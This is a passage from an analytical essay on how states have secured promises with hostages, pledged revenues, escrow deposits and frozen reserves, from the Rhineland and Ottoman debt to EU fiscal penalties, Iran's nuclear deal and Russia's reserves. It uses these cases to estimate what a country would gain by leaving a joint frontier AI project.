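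Germany fell behind on deliveries of timber and coal, and in January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied its main industrial region, the Ruhr, in addition to the Rhineland. The German government paid the Ruhr's workers to strike, largely with newly printed money, which worsened the inflation that then destroyed the currency. The Allies left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early, as part of a settlement that also set a new schedule of reparations, but Germany stopped paying within a few years. The absence of Allied garrisons made it possible for Hitler to send troops into the Rhineland in 1936, although Germany had promised to keep it free of them. The Allies did not respond with force.

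The size of the payments does not explain why one occupation succeeded and the other failed. Devereux and Smith cite an estimate that German reparations in the 1920s came to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Even if that is a yearly rate, France had paid three or four times that share in each of its three years. The terms may be part of the reason, since France owed a fixed sum and had a clear date for getting its territory back. But Thiers had also accepted the debt and meant to pay it off, whereas German politicians of almost every party rejected the treaty itself.

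### Pledged revenues

A state can also pledge income. In the nineteenth century, governments that wanted foreign loans often pledged a particular tax as security, such as the customs duties at a port. The treasury kept receiving the duties as long as the government paid its debts. If the government defaulted, the creditors or their governments might send officials to collect the tax.

The Ottoman Empire defaulted in the 1870s, and from 1881 a council representing its foreign lenders collected several of its taxes, including those on salt and spirits. In 1905 the United States took over the customs houses of the Dominican Republic, passed 45 per cent of the receipts to the Dominican government and kept the rest for the republic's creditors.

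Mitchener and Weidenmier (2010), in *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment*, measured what happened to countries placed under "supersanctions" between 1870 and 1913. These sanctions included gunboat diplomacy and "fiscal house arrest", in which outsiders controlled part of a defaulter's finances. Afterwards the countries managed their budgets with more discipline, the estimated chance of default on their new loans fell sharply, and they spent no further time in default.

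These results fit the view that creditors who can seize a revenue get paid. They are less useful for judging whether the pledge itself deters default, because every country in the group had already defaulted when the sanctions began. The sanctions also cannot be credited with all of the improvement. The Ottoman settlement of 1881, for example, also wrote off a large part of the debt, and a country that owes less is less likely to default, whoever collects its taxes.

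A pledged revenue costs a government almost nothing to post, since it goes on spending the money until it defaults. The drawback is that the forfeiture probability in the earlier formulas is lower, because a creditor has to seize a customs house, whereas money in escrow is already out of the owner's hands. Britain could seize one from a small debtor, but nobody could do the same to Britain. If the United States or Japan pledged tax receipts to the partners in an AI project, the partners would likewise depend on that government's willingness to hand the money over.

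Creditors could also be slow to leave, as Vattel had warned. Britain and France took charge of Egypt's finances after it defaulted in 1876. British troops occupied the country in 1882 and stayed for decades, although protecting bondholders was only one of Britain's reasons.

### What the record can prove

States demanded security when they did not trust each other, so simply comparing the failure rates of treaties with and without hostages is misleading. Suppose that, of a hundred treaties, fifty are between governments that trust each other and exchange no hostages, and ten of these fail. The other fifty are between suspicious governments that do exchange hostages. Thirty of these would fail without hostages, but with them only twenty do. A historian who counts broken treaties will find that those with hostages failed twice as often, even though the hostages prevented ten failures.

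There is also an opposite bias, which can make pledges look more effective than they were. The stronger side usually took the security, and it had other ways to punish a breach. Germany, for example, could have marched back towards Paris in 1873 if France had stopped paying. When the weaker side kept its word, fear of the victor's army may have been enough without any pledge.

A researcher could avoid both problems by finding cases in which security disappeared for reasons unrelated to the quarrels between the two states. Benzell and Cooke (2021) come close in *A Network of Thrones*, which uses data on royal family ties and wars in Europe from 1495 to 1918. Two rulers might be connected through a shared relative, such as a woman who was the aunt of one and the mother of the other. When she died of natural causes, the connection weakened at a time unrelated to politics. Benzell and Cooke found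 that wars became substantially more frequent and longer after such deaths. The proportion of monarchs with family ties to one another tripled over the period, which they think helps to explain why wars in Europe became less frequent.

This is much better evidence of cause and effect than a list of kept and broken treaties, but it is weaker evidence about hostages, because a shared relative was seldom security for a particular promise, and neither ruler forfeited her by breaking one. Her death might instead have led to war by removing a messenger or a peacemaker, or by opening a dispute over an inheritance. The data might show which explanation mattered if they record where each relative lived. If hostage value explains the effect, the death of a princess living at a rival's court should raise the risk of war more than the death of an equally close relative living elsewhere.

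Most of the older promises were also to perform definite acts, such as handing back a fortress or paying an indemnity, after which the holder could return the security. Members of an AI project would instead take on a continuing duty. The closest precedent is the Rhineland occupation, which secured a long list of continuing duties, many of them still unfulfilled when the garrisons left.

Forethought's proposal raises another difficulty, because the member best placed to succeed alone would be the United States, the strongest of the founders. In 1871 and 1919 the loser gave security to the winner. Among the cases here, the closest to a great power giving security without a crushing defeat is the bargain of 1748, in which Britain gave as hostages two noblemen who had no seats in Parliament.

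## The modern record: treaty deposits and assets held abroad

Governments no longer send noblemen abroad as security, but many keep large sums within reach of other governments, and euro area members have agreed to rules that can require a state to lodge a deposit. These cases show how custodians decide whether to withhold a government's money.

### Deposits in the euro area

Countries that share the euro promise to limit their borrowing, since a government that borrows too much may need its neighbours to rescue it. The Stability and Growth Pact sets the limits, including a budget deficit of no more than 3 per cent of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors budgets and recommends penalties, and ministers from the member states vote on them in the Council. Ministers have been reluctant to punish each other. In November 2003 the Commission asked them to move France and Germany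 a step closer to sanctions but could not get the majority it needed.

After the euro crisis, the European Parliament and the Council tried to make penalties harder to block. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) applies only to countries that use the euro, and its penalties build up in steps.

| Step | When it applies | What the government hands over | What happens to the money |
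|---|---|---|---|
| Interest-bearing deposit | The government ignored a warning that it was straying from its medium-term budget target, even if its deficit is below 3 per cent | 0.2 per cent of the previous year's GDP | The government gets it back with interest once it is on course again |
| Non-interest-bearing deposit | The Council finds an excessive deficit, and the government has already lodged the first deposit or has broken the rules especially seriously | 0.2 per cent of GDP | The government gets it back, without interest, once it has corrected the deficit |
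| Fine | The government has not taken effective action to correct the deficit | 0.2 per cent of GDP | It goes to the euro area's rescue fund |

The first deposit can be converted into the second, and the second into the fine, so the government only has to make up any shortfall. The first deposit costs a government almost nothing because it earns interest, but the second earns none. For Spain in 2015, a second deposit of 0.2 per cent of GDP would have been about €2.2 billion. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, it would have cost Spain about €43 million a year in lost interest.

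The voting rule is the most inventive part of the scheme. The Commission's recommendation takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers (roughly 55 per cent of the states, with 65 per cent of the population) rejects it within ten days, whereas a proposal normally fails unless enough ministers vote for it. An offender's allies therefore have to assemble a majority to save it, when before they only had to prevent one. This should raise q, the chance that an offender loses its money. But the Commission still has to make the recommendation, and the offender has ten days to send a "reasoned request" that the penalty be reduced or cancelled. The regulation does not define what counts as a good reason.

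The cases of Spain and Portugal tested the scheme in 2016. Both countries had been under the excessive deficit procedure since 2009, before the regulation existed, so neither had lodged a deposit, and the fine was the first step that applied to them. On 12 July the Council found that neither had taken effective action. This legally obliged the Commission to propose a fine, as it explained in *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016). The standard fine was €2,162 million for Spain and €359 million for Portugal.

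The Council could reduce a fine because of exceptional economic circumstances, but it found none. Spain's economy had grown by 3.2 per cent in 2015, and Portugal's had been recovering since 2013. The Council cancelled both fines on 9 August at the two governments' request. In *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2017), the published decision on Spain, it accepted that Spain had made no cumulative budget effort in 2013–15, although the recommended effort was 3 per cent of GDP. But it cancelled the fine because of Spain's earlier reforms, its difficult economic conditions and the new promises of a caretaker government.

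Portugal argued that a fine would make it harder to reduce its deficit. In *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), the Council rejected that argument because the fine was too small to matter, but cancelled the fine, citing Portugal's past efforts and new commitments. Spain's deadline for bringing its deficit below 3 per cent was also extended to the end of 2018, and Portugal's to the end of 2016, according to Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal*.

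The leniency can be defended. Unemployment in Spain had reached 26 per cent in 2013, and taking €2 billion from its taxpayers would not have created any jobs. Both countries met their new deadlines, although a growing economy made that much easier. But the decision also gave other governments reason to think that good explanations and new promises might be enough to escape a fine. Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, had given a similar impression a few months earlier when he said that France had received so much leeway on its deficit because it was France.

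The penalty may also have been too small to deter. A government that skips budget cuts worth 3 per cent of GDP doesn't gain that full amount, because the country has to repay what it borrows. But if ministers facing an election valued the delay at even 0.3 per cent of GDP, they would have been better off paying the fine.

The EU has collected fines for a narrower offence, misreporting deficit or debt figures, for which the same regulation allows fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP. In 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its figures, and in 2018 Austria paid about €27 million for false accounts in Salzburg. Both fines were very small. A government can also dispute whether it has taken "effective action" much more easily than whether its accounts were wrong.

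### Smaller penalties that somebody might impose

In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission cites an internal review which found that both the Commission and the Council had been reluctant to impose financial sanctions. It concluded that its penalties were too large to use and proposed lowering them so that the institutions would feel freer to impose them.

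The 2024 reform of the budget rules applied this idea to the last stage of the procedure, which a government reaches if it also ignores a formal notice to cut its deficit. Under the amended *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997), the fine at that stage is up to 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months until the government takes effective action. The reform also abolished the procedure that triggered the interest-bearing deposit, so the first step in the table could no longer happen. But it left the 2011 regulation unchanged, so a government could owe 0.2 per cent of GDP for an early failure and only 0.05 per cent, at least at first, for a later and more serious one.

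To remove this inconsistency, the Commission proposed in October 2025 to delete both deposits and cut the earlier fine to at most 0.02 per cent of GDP every six months. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 June 2026. According to Bion's *Agreement between European Parliament and EU Council on reform*, sanctions will be more gradual and less severe but more automatic. The final text went to the member states' ambassadors for confirmation on 24 June, as listed in the Council's *Fiscal Consistency Package* (2026). No government has ever lodged either deposit, and both will be abolished if the new law follows the Commission's proposal.

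The earlier calculations treated the size of a deposit and the chance of forfeiture as independent. The Commission's reasoning implies that a custodian will look for a reason not to impose a penalty it finds embarrassingly large, so a large deposit can deter less than a small one. On Spain's 2015 figures, the proposed fine would be about €216 million every six months, or €865 million over two years. If that fine were certain, it would deter a government more than the old €2,162 million fine if the government thought it had less than a 40 per cent chance of having to pay the old one.

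That reasoning is reassuring only when the gain from cheating is small. If leaving an AI project were worth $100 billion, a custodian willing to take $10 billion but not $125 billion would be no use. The partners would need a way to make a very large forfeiture easy to carry out.

Another problem with the EU's deposits was that a government had to pay one only after breaking the rules, so the Commission would have been demanding money from a country already in trouble. If members instead pay when they join, as in Gerber and Wichardt's climate scheme, the custodian only has to keep the money it already holds when one of them breaks the rules.

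### Iran's oil money in instalments

Money that a state did not offer can also serve as security. Under an American law that took effect in February 2013, countries that still bought Iranian oil had to keep the payments in local bank accounts, or their banks would face sanctions. Iran could spend the money mainly on goods from the buyer's own country. By late 2013 it had about $100 billion abroad that it could not use freely.

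In November 2013 Iran reached an interim agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would limit its nuclear programme while the parties negotiated a final deal, and the United States would give Iran access, in instalments, to some of its money held abroad. The parties extended the arrangement twice.

| Period | Money released | What Iran did in return |
|---|---|---|
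| January to July 2014 | $4.2 billion in eight instalments | Stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent, got rid of its stock of gas enriched to nearly 20 per cent, stopped adding centrifuges and accepted daily inspections |
| July to November 2014 | $2.8 billion | Kept those limits and began turning more of its 20 per cent material into reactor fuel |
| November 2014 to June 2015 | $4.9 billion, at $700 million a month | Kept those limits and turned further material into fuel |

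In the first period, Iran received two instalments of $450 million for diluting half of its uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, one when the work was half done and the other when it was complete. The other six instalments, of $550 million each, came roughly once a month as long as Iran kept to the rest of its limits. The last fell due on the final day of the six months, so Iran had something to lose until the end. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, reported regularly on Iran's compliance.

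Schelling advised dividing a large exchange into small ones, and the negotiators did so. The United States would have lost at most a month or two of payments if Iran had cheated, and Iran could have resumed enriching to 20 per cent if the payments had stopped. The money still to come was always far larger than the next instalment. Over the three periods Iran received $11.9 billion of about $100 billion.

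Iran kept to the main limits throughout, but the instalments only partly explain this. Sanctions had cut Iran's oil exports by about half, which cost it several billion dollars a month, and only a final agreement would bring those sales back. Iran therefore had a reason to keep negotiating whether or not it received $700 million a month. The instalments may have mattered more as proof that the United States would keep its promises, since neither government trusted the other.

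The final agreement of July 2015 used the same method with much larger steps. Before receiving any further relief, Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, reduce its stock of enriched uranium from around 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms, and disable the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. Inspectors confirmed this in January 2016, and the rest of the money became available. Iran already owed much of the total to China and other creditors, so it could spend only part of it, with estimates ranging from about $30 billion to over $50 billion.

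After that the United States held much less of Iran's money, and it had never put up any security of its own. In May 2018 President Trump left the agreement and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran stayed within its limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. Security on both sides might have made leaving more expensive for the United States. But Trump regarded the agreement as a bad bargain, and a deposit would have changed his mind only if it mattered more to him than keeping a campaign promise.

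Iran and the United States had used a neutral custodian once before, in January 1981. The Bank of England held nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets in escrow and released them after Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran.

A later arrangement worked less well for Iran. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, about $6 billion of its oil money moved from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, for Iran to spend on food and medicine. The prisoners went home, but in October, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials indicated that they and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money for the time being. Iran had done its part of the bargain, but the United States objected to its support for Hamas, and Qatar depended on American goodwill.

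### Russia's reserves and the invasion of Ukraine

Central banks hold reserves of foreign currency to pay for imports and support their own currencies. They usually keep these reserves as bonds and deposits in the countries that issue the foreign currency. The governments of those countries could freeze or seize the reserves, so the reserves are a kind of hostage even when no treaty makes them one.

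Russia had about $640 billion of reserves when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada announced that they would stop its central bank from using the reserves they could reach, and Japan soon joined them. Together they immobilised roughly $300 billion, nearly half the total. It was probably the largest sum that any state has had at risk abroad when it started a war, and it did not prevent the invasion.

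One possible explanation is that Russia did not expect the loss. Sergei Lavrov, its foreign minister, said a month later that nobody forecasting Western sanctions had thought of this one. He had a motive to present the freeze as outrageous, but the way Russia held its reserves supports his claim. After 2017 the central bank cut the dollar's share of its reserves from nearly half to about 11 per cent. It bought Chinese yuan and gold, and stored the gold at home. Yet at the start of 2022 it held about a third of its reserves in euros, as well as some sterling and yen. Russia seems to have feared an American freeze but thought that Europe would not join in. Western governments had not frozen the central bank's reserves after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Before the invasion, Western leaders threatened severe consequences but did not publicly say they would freeze them.

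The loss may also have been too small. The frozen $300 billion was about a sixth of Russia's yearly output, but high oil and gas prices gave Russia a current-account surplus of more than $200 billion in 2022. It earned most of the frozen sum again within about a year and a half. Russia had protected the other half of its reserves beforehand. Western governments had not confiscated the frozen half, so Moscow could hope to get it back in a later settlement.

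A third explanation is that no sum would have been enough, because Vladimir Putin wanted control of Ukraine for reasons of history, security and personal legacy. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. A leader with such aims may value success at far more than $300 billion, or may not think about it in terms of money at all.

Russia's decision to go on fighting after the freeze does not prove this, because the money gave it little reason to stop. Western governments have said that the reserves will stay frozen until Russia compensates Ukraine, and in February 2025 the World Bank and its partners estimated that rebuilding Ukraine would cost $524 billion. A Russian government that withdrew its troops and accepted those terms would owe more than it got back. The custodians had in effect committed the money to paying for past damage, so it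 no longer deterred further damage.

The evidence that Russia expected a small loss is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would not have given up its goals for any sum. If Moscow saw a 10 per cent chance of losing $300 billion, its expected loss was $30 billion, less than 2 per cent of Russia's GDP, and a government with ordinary ambitions might have accepted that. The invasion shows that Russia expected to gain more than it lost, even counting the other sanctions and the cost of the war it thought it would have to fight. It doesn't show what Putin would have done if he had been certain of losing the money. An AI treaty could remove some of the doubt about whether the money would be lost by naming the offence and the sum in advance, but it could do nothing about a leader of the third kind.

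### Where the money stands

Most of Russia's frozen reserves, about €210 billion, are in the European Union, mostly with Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and central banks. As the bonds among them matured, Euroclear invested the cash and made a profit of several billion euros a year. In 2024 the EU began sending most of that profit to Ukraine, and the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from the profits.

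In late 2025 the Commission proposed using the cash itself for a much larger loan, which Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium objected. Its prime minister, Bart De Wever, feared that Russia might win a lawsuit and that Belgium would have to find a sum equal to about a third of its yearly output. He wanted the other members to guarantee that they would share the whole risk. They could not agree to this, and in December EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets instead. By then Russia's central bank had sued Euroclear in a Moscow court for about $230 billion.

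The EU made one lasting change that month. Until then its members had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia, both friendlier to Moscow than the rest, could have released the money by voting no. The members replaced this with a regulation that needs only a qualified majority and has no expiry date. The reserves, which still belonged to Russia, were now due to remain frozen through late 2026 and beyond unless ministers voted to release them. The Commission had designed a similar reversal of the default for the euro area's deposits, but the custodians already held Russia's money, so no further action was needed to keep it.

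### Reserves as collateral

Some economists had described reserves as security long before the invasion. In *The US Current Account Deficit and Economic Development*, Dooley, Folkerts-Landau and Garber (2004) tried to explain why a poor country such as China was lending so much to the United States at low interest. Foreign companies were building factories in China that its government could one day seize, and they would be more willing to invest if China had something to lose. China had sold the United States more goods than it bought, and had taken American bonds in return. If it seized the factories, the United States could refuse to honour the bonds. They argued that the reserves served as collateral for the factories, and that the low interest was part of what China paid for foreign investment.

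China did not seize the factories, but it had other good reasons not to, since it wanted more foreign investment and the export jobs that came with it. Many economists thought China's reserves were better explained by a wish to hold down its exchange rate or protect itself from a financial crisis. Critics could reasonably have doubted that Western governments would withhold a large country's reserves, but the Russian freeze at least confirms that part of the theory.

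Russia also responded to the freeze by seizing Western businesses. In 2023 it put the local operations of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg under the control of its own appointees. About €17 billion belonging to Euroclear's clients is stuck in Russia. Each side holds some of the other's property, as in Williamson's reciprocal arrangements. Russia holds less, but its holdings still make Western governments more cautious about confiscating Russian assets.

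Dooley, Folkerts-Landau and Garber argued in *US Sanctions Reinforce the Dollar's Dominance* (2022) that countries hold dollars partly because the United States can seize them, since collateral reassures a partner only if it can be seized. On this view the freeze would make the dollar more useful. Other economists expected governments to move their money out of reach. Gold purchases give some support to this, as central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024. Both may be right about different governments, because a state that wants foreign partners to trust it has a reason to leave money with them, while one that expects a quarrel has a reason to bring it home. An AI project would want members of the first kind, but a member could become the second kind as its own prospects improved.

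### What the custodians' conduct implies

The deterrence condition treats forfeiture as a single event with probability q. In practice, governments lose the use of their money much more readily than the money itself. Western governments took two days to announce the freeze of Russia's reserves, but almost four years later they had taken only the profits. If a state expects to get $300 billion back after ten years without interest, and could otherwise have earned 5 per cent a year, it has lost about $116 billion in today's money. A deposit with a custodian that will freeze but never confiscate is therefore worth perhaps 40 per cent of its face value as a deterrent, if the state expects the freeze to last that long.

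The delay came largely from the question of who would pay if the confiscation turned out to be illegal. Belgium would have carried most of that risk for a benefit that all of Ukraine's supporters would share. An escrow treaty could settle this in advance by having each depositor waive in writing any right to sue the custodian, and having all members promise to cover its losses jointly. EU members, which trust each other more than most states do, could not agree on such a promise once €210 billion was at stake, but it would presumably be easier to agree before anyone knew whose money would be confiscated.

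A custodian's relationship with the offender seems to matter even more. The Council pardoned Spain and Portugal, whose ministers sat on the Council and would later vote on other countries' penalties. Western governments were much harder on Russia and Iran, from whom they wanted few favours. A member that left a joint AI project would begin as a partner, like Spain. The others might start to treat it as an adversary only when its own AI had become dangerous, and by then the deposit might no longer deter it.

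Governments on bad terms with a custodian worry instead about w, the yearly chance of losing a deposit wrongly. Iran's $6 billion in Qatar is one example. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It then set half aside for a fund to benefit Afghans while victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks pursued the other half in court. The Bank of England refused to hand over gold worth nearly $2 billion to Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela, because Britain recognised his rival as president. Neither the Afghan nor the Venezuelan assets secured a promise, so these were not forfeitures, but they show that a depositor can lose access when its government changes or when a court or foreign minister disputes who the government is.

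The decisions described here are too few and too varied to yield numerical estimates of q or w. They are also unrepresentative, because when the threat of losing money stops a government from breaking a promise, the custodian has nothing to decide and the success leaves little trace. Most of this money was in a foreign account for reasons other than securing a promise. No government has yet voluntarily put a large sum in escrow under a treaty that specified exactly which act would forfeit it.

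## Estimates: what leaving a frontier AI project could be worth

To set a deposit, partners in a frontier AI project would have to estimate what a member would gain by leaving. That gain is easy to overestimate, because a state that stayed in the project would still receive much of the value of AI, which forecasts put at trillions of dollars.

### What counts as a gain

A state that leaves will try to build frontier AI on its own. Let p be its chance of success, V the value of success once it no longer has to follow the project's rules, C the cost of catching up alone, and M what it would have received as a member. Its gain from leaving is then:

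G = pV − C − M

Suppose frontier AI would be worth $10 trillion to a state that built it alone, while membership in the joint project would be worth $3 trillion. If a state that left had an even chance of success and catching up cost $1 trillion, its expected gain from leaving would be 5 − 1 − 3 = $1 trillion, a tenth of what the AI is worth.

In Forethought's proposal, members receive a share of the profits, votes, and the right to buy frontier chips. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent, an average of just under 2 per cent each. A state that left and trained frontier models without permission would lose all this. It would also lose what the proposal offers to well-behaved outsiders, including access to the project's models, and the members would stop trading AI products with it. It could therefore end up worse off than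 a state that had never joined.

A departing state's chance of success depends on what it can take with it. The United States would host half of the project's chips, and the other founding countries would host the other half, with about 6 per cent of the total in each. A government that seized the data centre on its soil might find that the shared kill switches had disabled the chips. Because the model's weights would be divided, it might also get just a fragment of them, which it could decrypt only if two-thirds of the founders agreed.

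These calculations compare three kinds of member. The equity shares come from Forethought's proposal, and the economies are about the size of the Dutch, British and American ones, but the chances are guesses.

| | Member without its own frontier compute | Middle power with some | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | $1 trillion | $4 trillion | $30 trillion |
| Share of the project | 1.9% | 1.9% | 52% |
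| Chance of building frontier AI alone | 2% | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of winning a decisive lead, if one is possible | 0.1% | 5% | 80% |

### If frontier AI is a valuable business

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (see WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). That figure includes stock options and similar claims on the company. Without them, the valuation was about $1.1 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hoped in September to raise money at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion but settled for $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a first instalment in early November. On 1 December, OpenAI was still looking for investors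 to complete the round, and Anthropic was trading at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

These valuations mostly reflect investors' hopes about the future. Investors were paying about 17 times Anthropic's annualized October sales of $81 billion, and OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. The valuations also change quickly. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion in early October, and some were considering $1.1 trillion a month later. A deposit based on such figures could be twice as large as necessary or half as large, depending on the month the partners signed.

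Together the two companies were worth about $2.65 trillion, a rough value for the whole project if AI turns out to be an ordinary, though very large, industry. A middle power's 1.9 per cent share would be worth about $50 billion. If the country left and succeeded, it would have a company like Anthropic that could not sell to the project's members. The United States and its allies produce more than half of the world's output, so suppose the company would be worth $700 billion, half as much as Anthropic.

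Catching up would be expensive. Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity and will owe much of it even if demand falls short. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Even if catching up cost only $100 billion, the middle power would expect to lose $10 billion by leaving (140 − 100 − 50). The member without frontier compute would expect to lose about $136 billion, because its 2 per cent chance of success is worth only $14 billion.

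The United States is in a different position because its companies already have the chips. By leaving, it would exchange a guaranteed 52 per cent of $2.65 trillion for a 90 per cent chance of all of it, an expected gain of about $1 trillion. The gain would go mainly to shareholders, so a government that counted only the tax on company profits, at the federal rate of 21 per cent, would value it at about $0.2 trillion.

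### If frontier AI speeds up economic growth

Many of the benefits of AI would go to people who use it rather than to the companies that make it. Economists disagree about how large these benefits could be. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow several times faster than it ever has. It finds such growth plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but warns against high confidence. Most economists don't expect a large acceleration, and sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they raise output.

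Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines what could happen if growth did accelerate. Once machines can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on building more machine workers, which produce more output, so its growth rate rises with the size of its economy. If one country produces 3 units and grows at 3 per cent a year, another produces 1 unit and grows at 1 per cent, and each growth rate rises in proportion to output, then after thirty years the first produces 30 units and the second about 1.4. The first country's output has gone from three times the second's to about 21 times.

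Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow as a single bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could together outgrow it. To avoid this, it would first have to produce more than half of the world's output. Forethought thinks this is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise could bring the American share to about 70 per cent.

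The United States would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology, which may be the hardest part. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might, for instance, teach workers in an existing German factory to build robots, which would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined effort to prevent such sales. Copying isn't automatic, though. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

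For a middle power, this argument is mostly a reason to stay. Such a country produces about 3 per cent of the world's output, and leaving would put it outside a bloc that produces more than half. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided that other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. But Forethought's project would impose an embargo on a member that left to train its own models.

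Suppose, as a rough estimate, that success outside the project would make a country's output 10 per cent higher, on average over ten years, than if it had stayed, and that failure would make it 10 per cent lower. That gain would require about two percentage points of extra growth a year. The United States would then have a 90 per cent chance of gaining $30 trillion and a 10 per cent chance of losing $30 trillion, for an expected gain of $24 trillion. The middle power would have a 20 per cent chance of gaining $4 trillion and an 80 per cent chance of losing $4 trillion, for an expected loss of $2.4 trillion. The smaller member would expect to lose almost $1 trillion. These figures already compare leaving with staying, so M does not need to be subtracted.

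The American figure is the least certain. If other countries copied new technology so quickly that success or failure moved output by only 2 per cent, the gain would fall to about $5 trillion. But if the United States could reach 70 per cent of world output, it would have an extra $54 trillion a year even at today's level of world output. Raising its chance of reaching that share by ten percentage points would be worth over $5 trillion a year.

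### If frontier AI brings a decisive lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements by people who believe AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects that superintelligence would soon leave other armed forces "hopelessly outclassed" and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI might give a state this advantage by finding an enemy's missiles and submarines, so that a first strike could destroy them with little risk of retaliation.

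Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible. The attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, but a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists other doubts. James Fearon, who described commitment problems as a cause of war, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to erase any lead before its owner could use it.

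However, the defender may not have time for countermeasures. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building the first of its newest class of missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to its warheads usually take a decade. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a deterrent designed for slower progress might fail.

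The doubters have the better case if progress is gradual, because an attacker has to find nearly all of a defender's weapons, while the defender needs only a few of them to survive. Nobody has relevant experience of very sudden progress. The size of a deposit, though, should depend on what the government thinking of leaving believes, because it may leave in pursuit of an advantage that turns out not to exist.

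A decisive advantage has no market price. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, avoid this problem by measuring it against what a state already has. They consider two powers that have agreed to restrain AI development, and assume that if one cheats, the agreement collapses and both race. Staying in the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Cheating pays only if:

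W × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the cheater wins) > 1

As an example, they set W at 1.5. A state that valued land and resources in proportion to their quantity might put W between 2 and 10, while one that cared only about keeping what it had would put it near 1. They set the chance that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe at 10 per cent. Half of the machine-learning researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more, and an unrestrained race would presumably be riskier. With these numbers, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is at least 74 per cent.

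If everything a state has is worth 25 years of its output, the United States has $750 trillion at stake. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, leaving the project is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 times as much to it as staying, a gain of 8 per cent, or $60 trillion. The middle power has $100 trillion at stake, and leaving is worth about 7 per cent as much to it as staying, so it would lose $93 trillion.

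| Assumption about frontier AI | Member without its own frontier compute | Middle power with some | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | −$0.14 trillion | −$0.01 trillion | +$1 trillion |
| Economic | −$1 trillion | −$2.4 trillion | +$24 trillion |
| Strategic | −$25 trillion | −$93 trillion | +$60 trillion |

The strategic losses are so large because the model treats losing the race as losing everything. That overstates the loss for a middle power, whose former partners would probably not conquer it. But a middle power could still lose a great deal. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and a state that left the project would give up its vote in that government.

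China would fall between the middle power and the United States. Forethought's proposal would invite it to buy a stake but would not make it a founder. If China held 10 per cent, had a 70 per cent chance of building frontier AI alone, and could sell only outside the project's markets, leaving would be worth about $0.2 trillion to it under the commercial assumption. Under the economic assumption, with yearly output of $20 trillion, leaving would be worth about $8 trillion. Under the strategic assumption, China would lose by leaving unless it thought its chance of winning was above 74 per cent.

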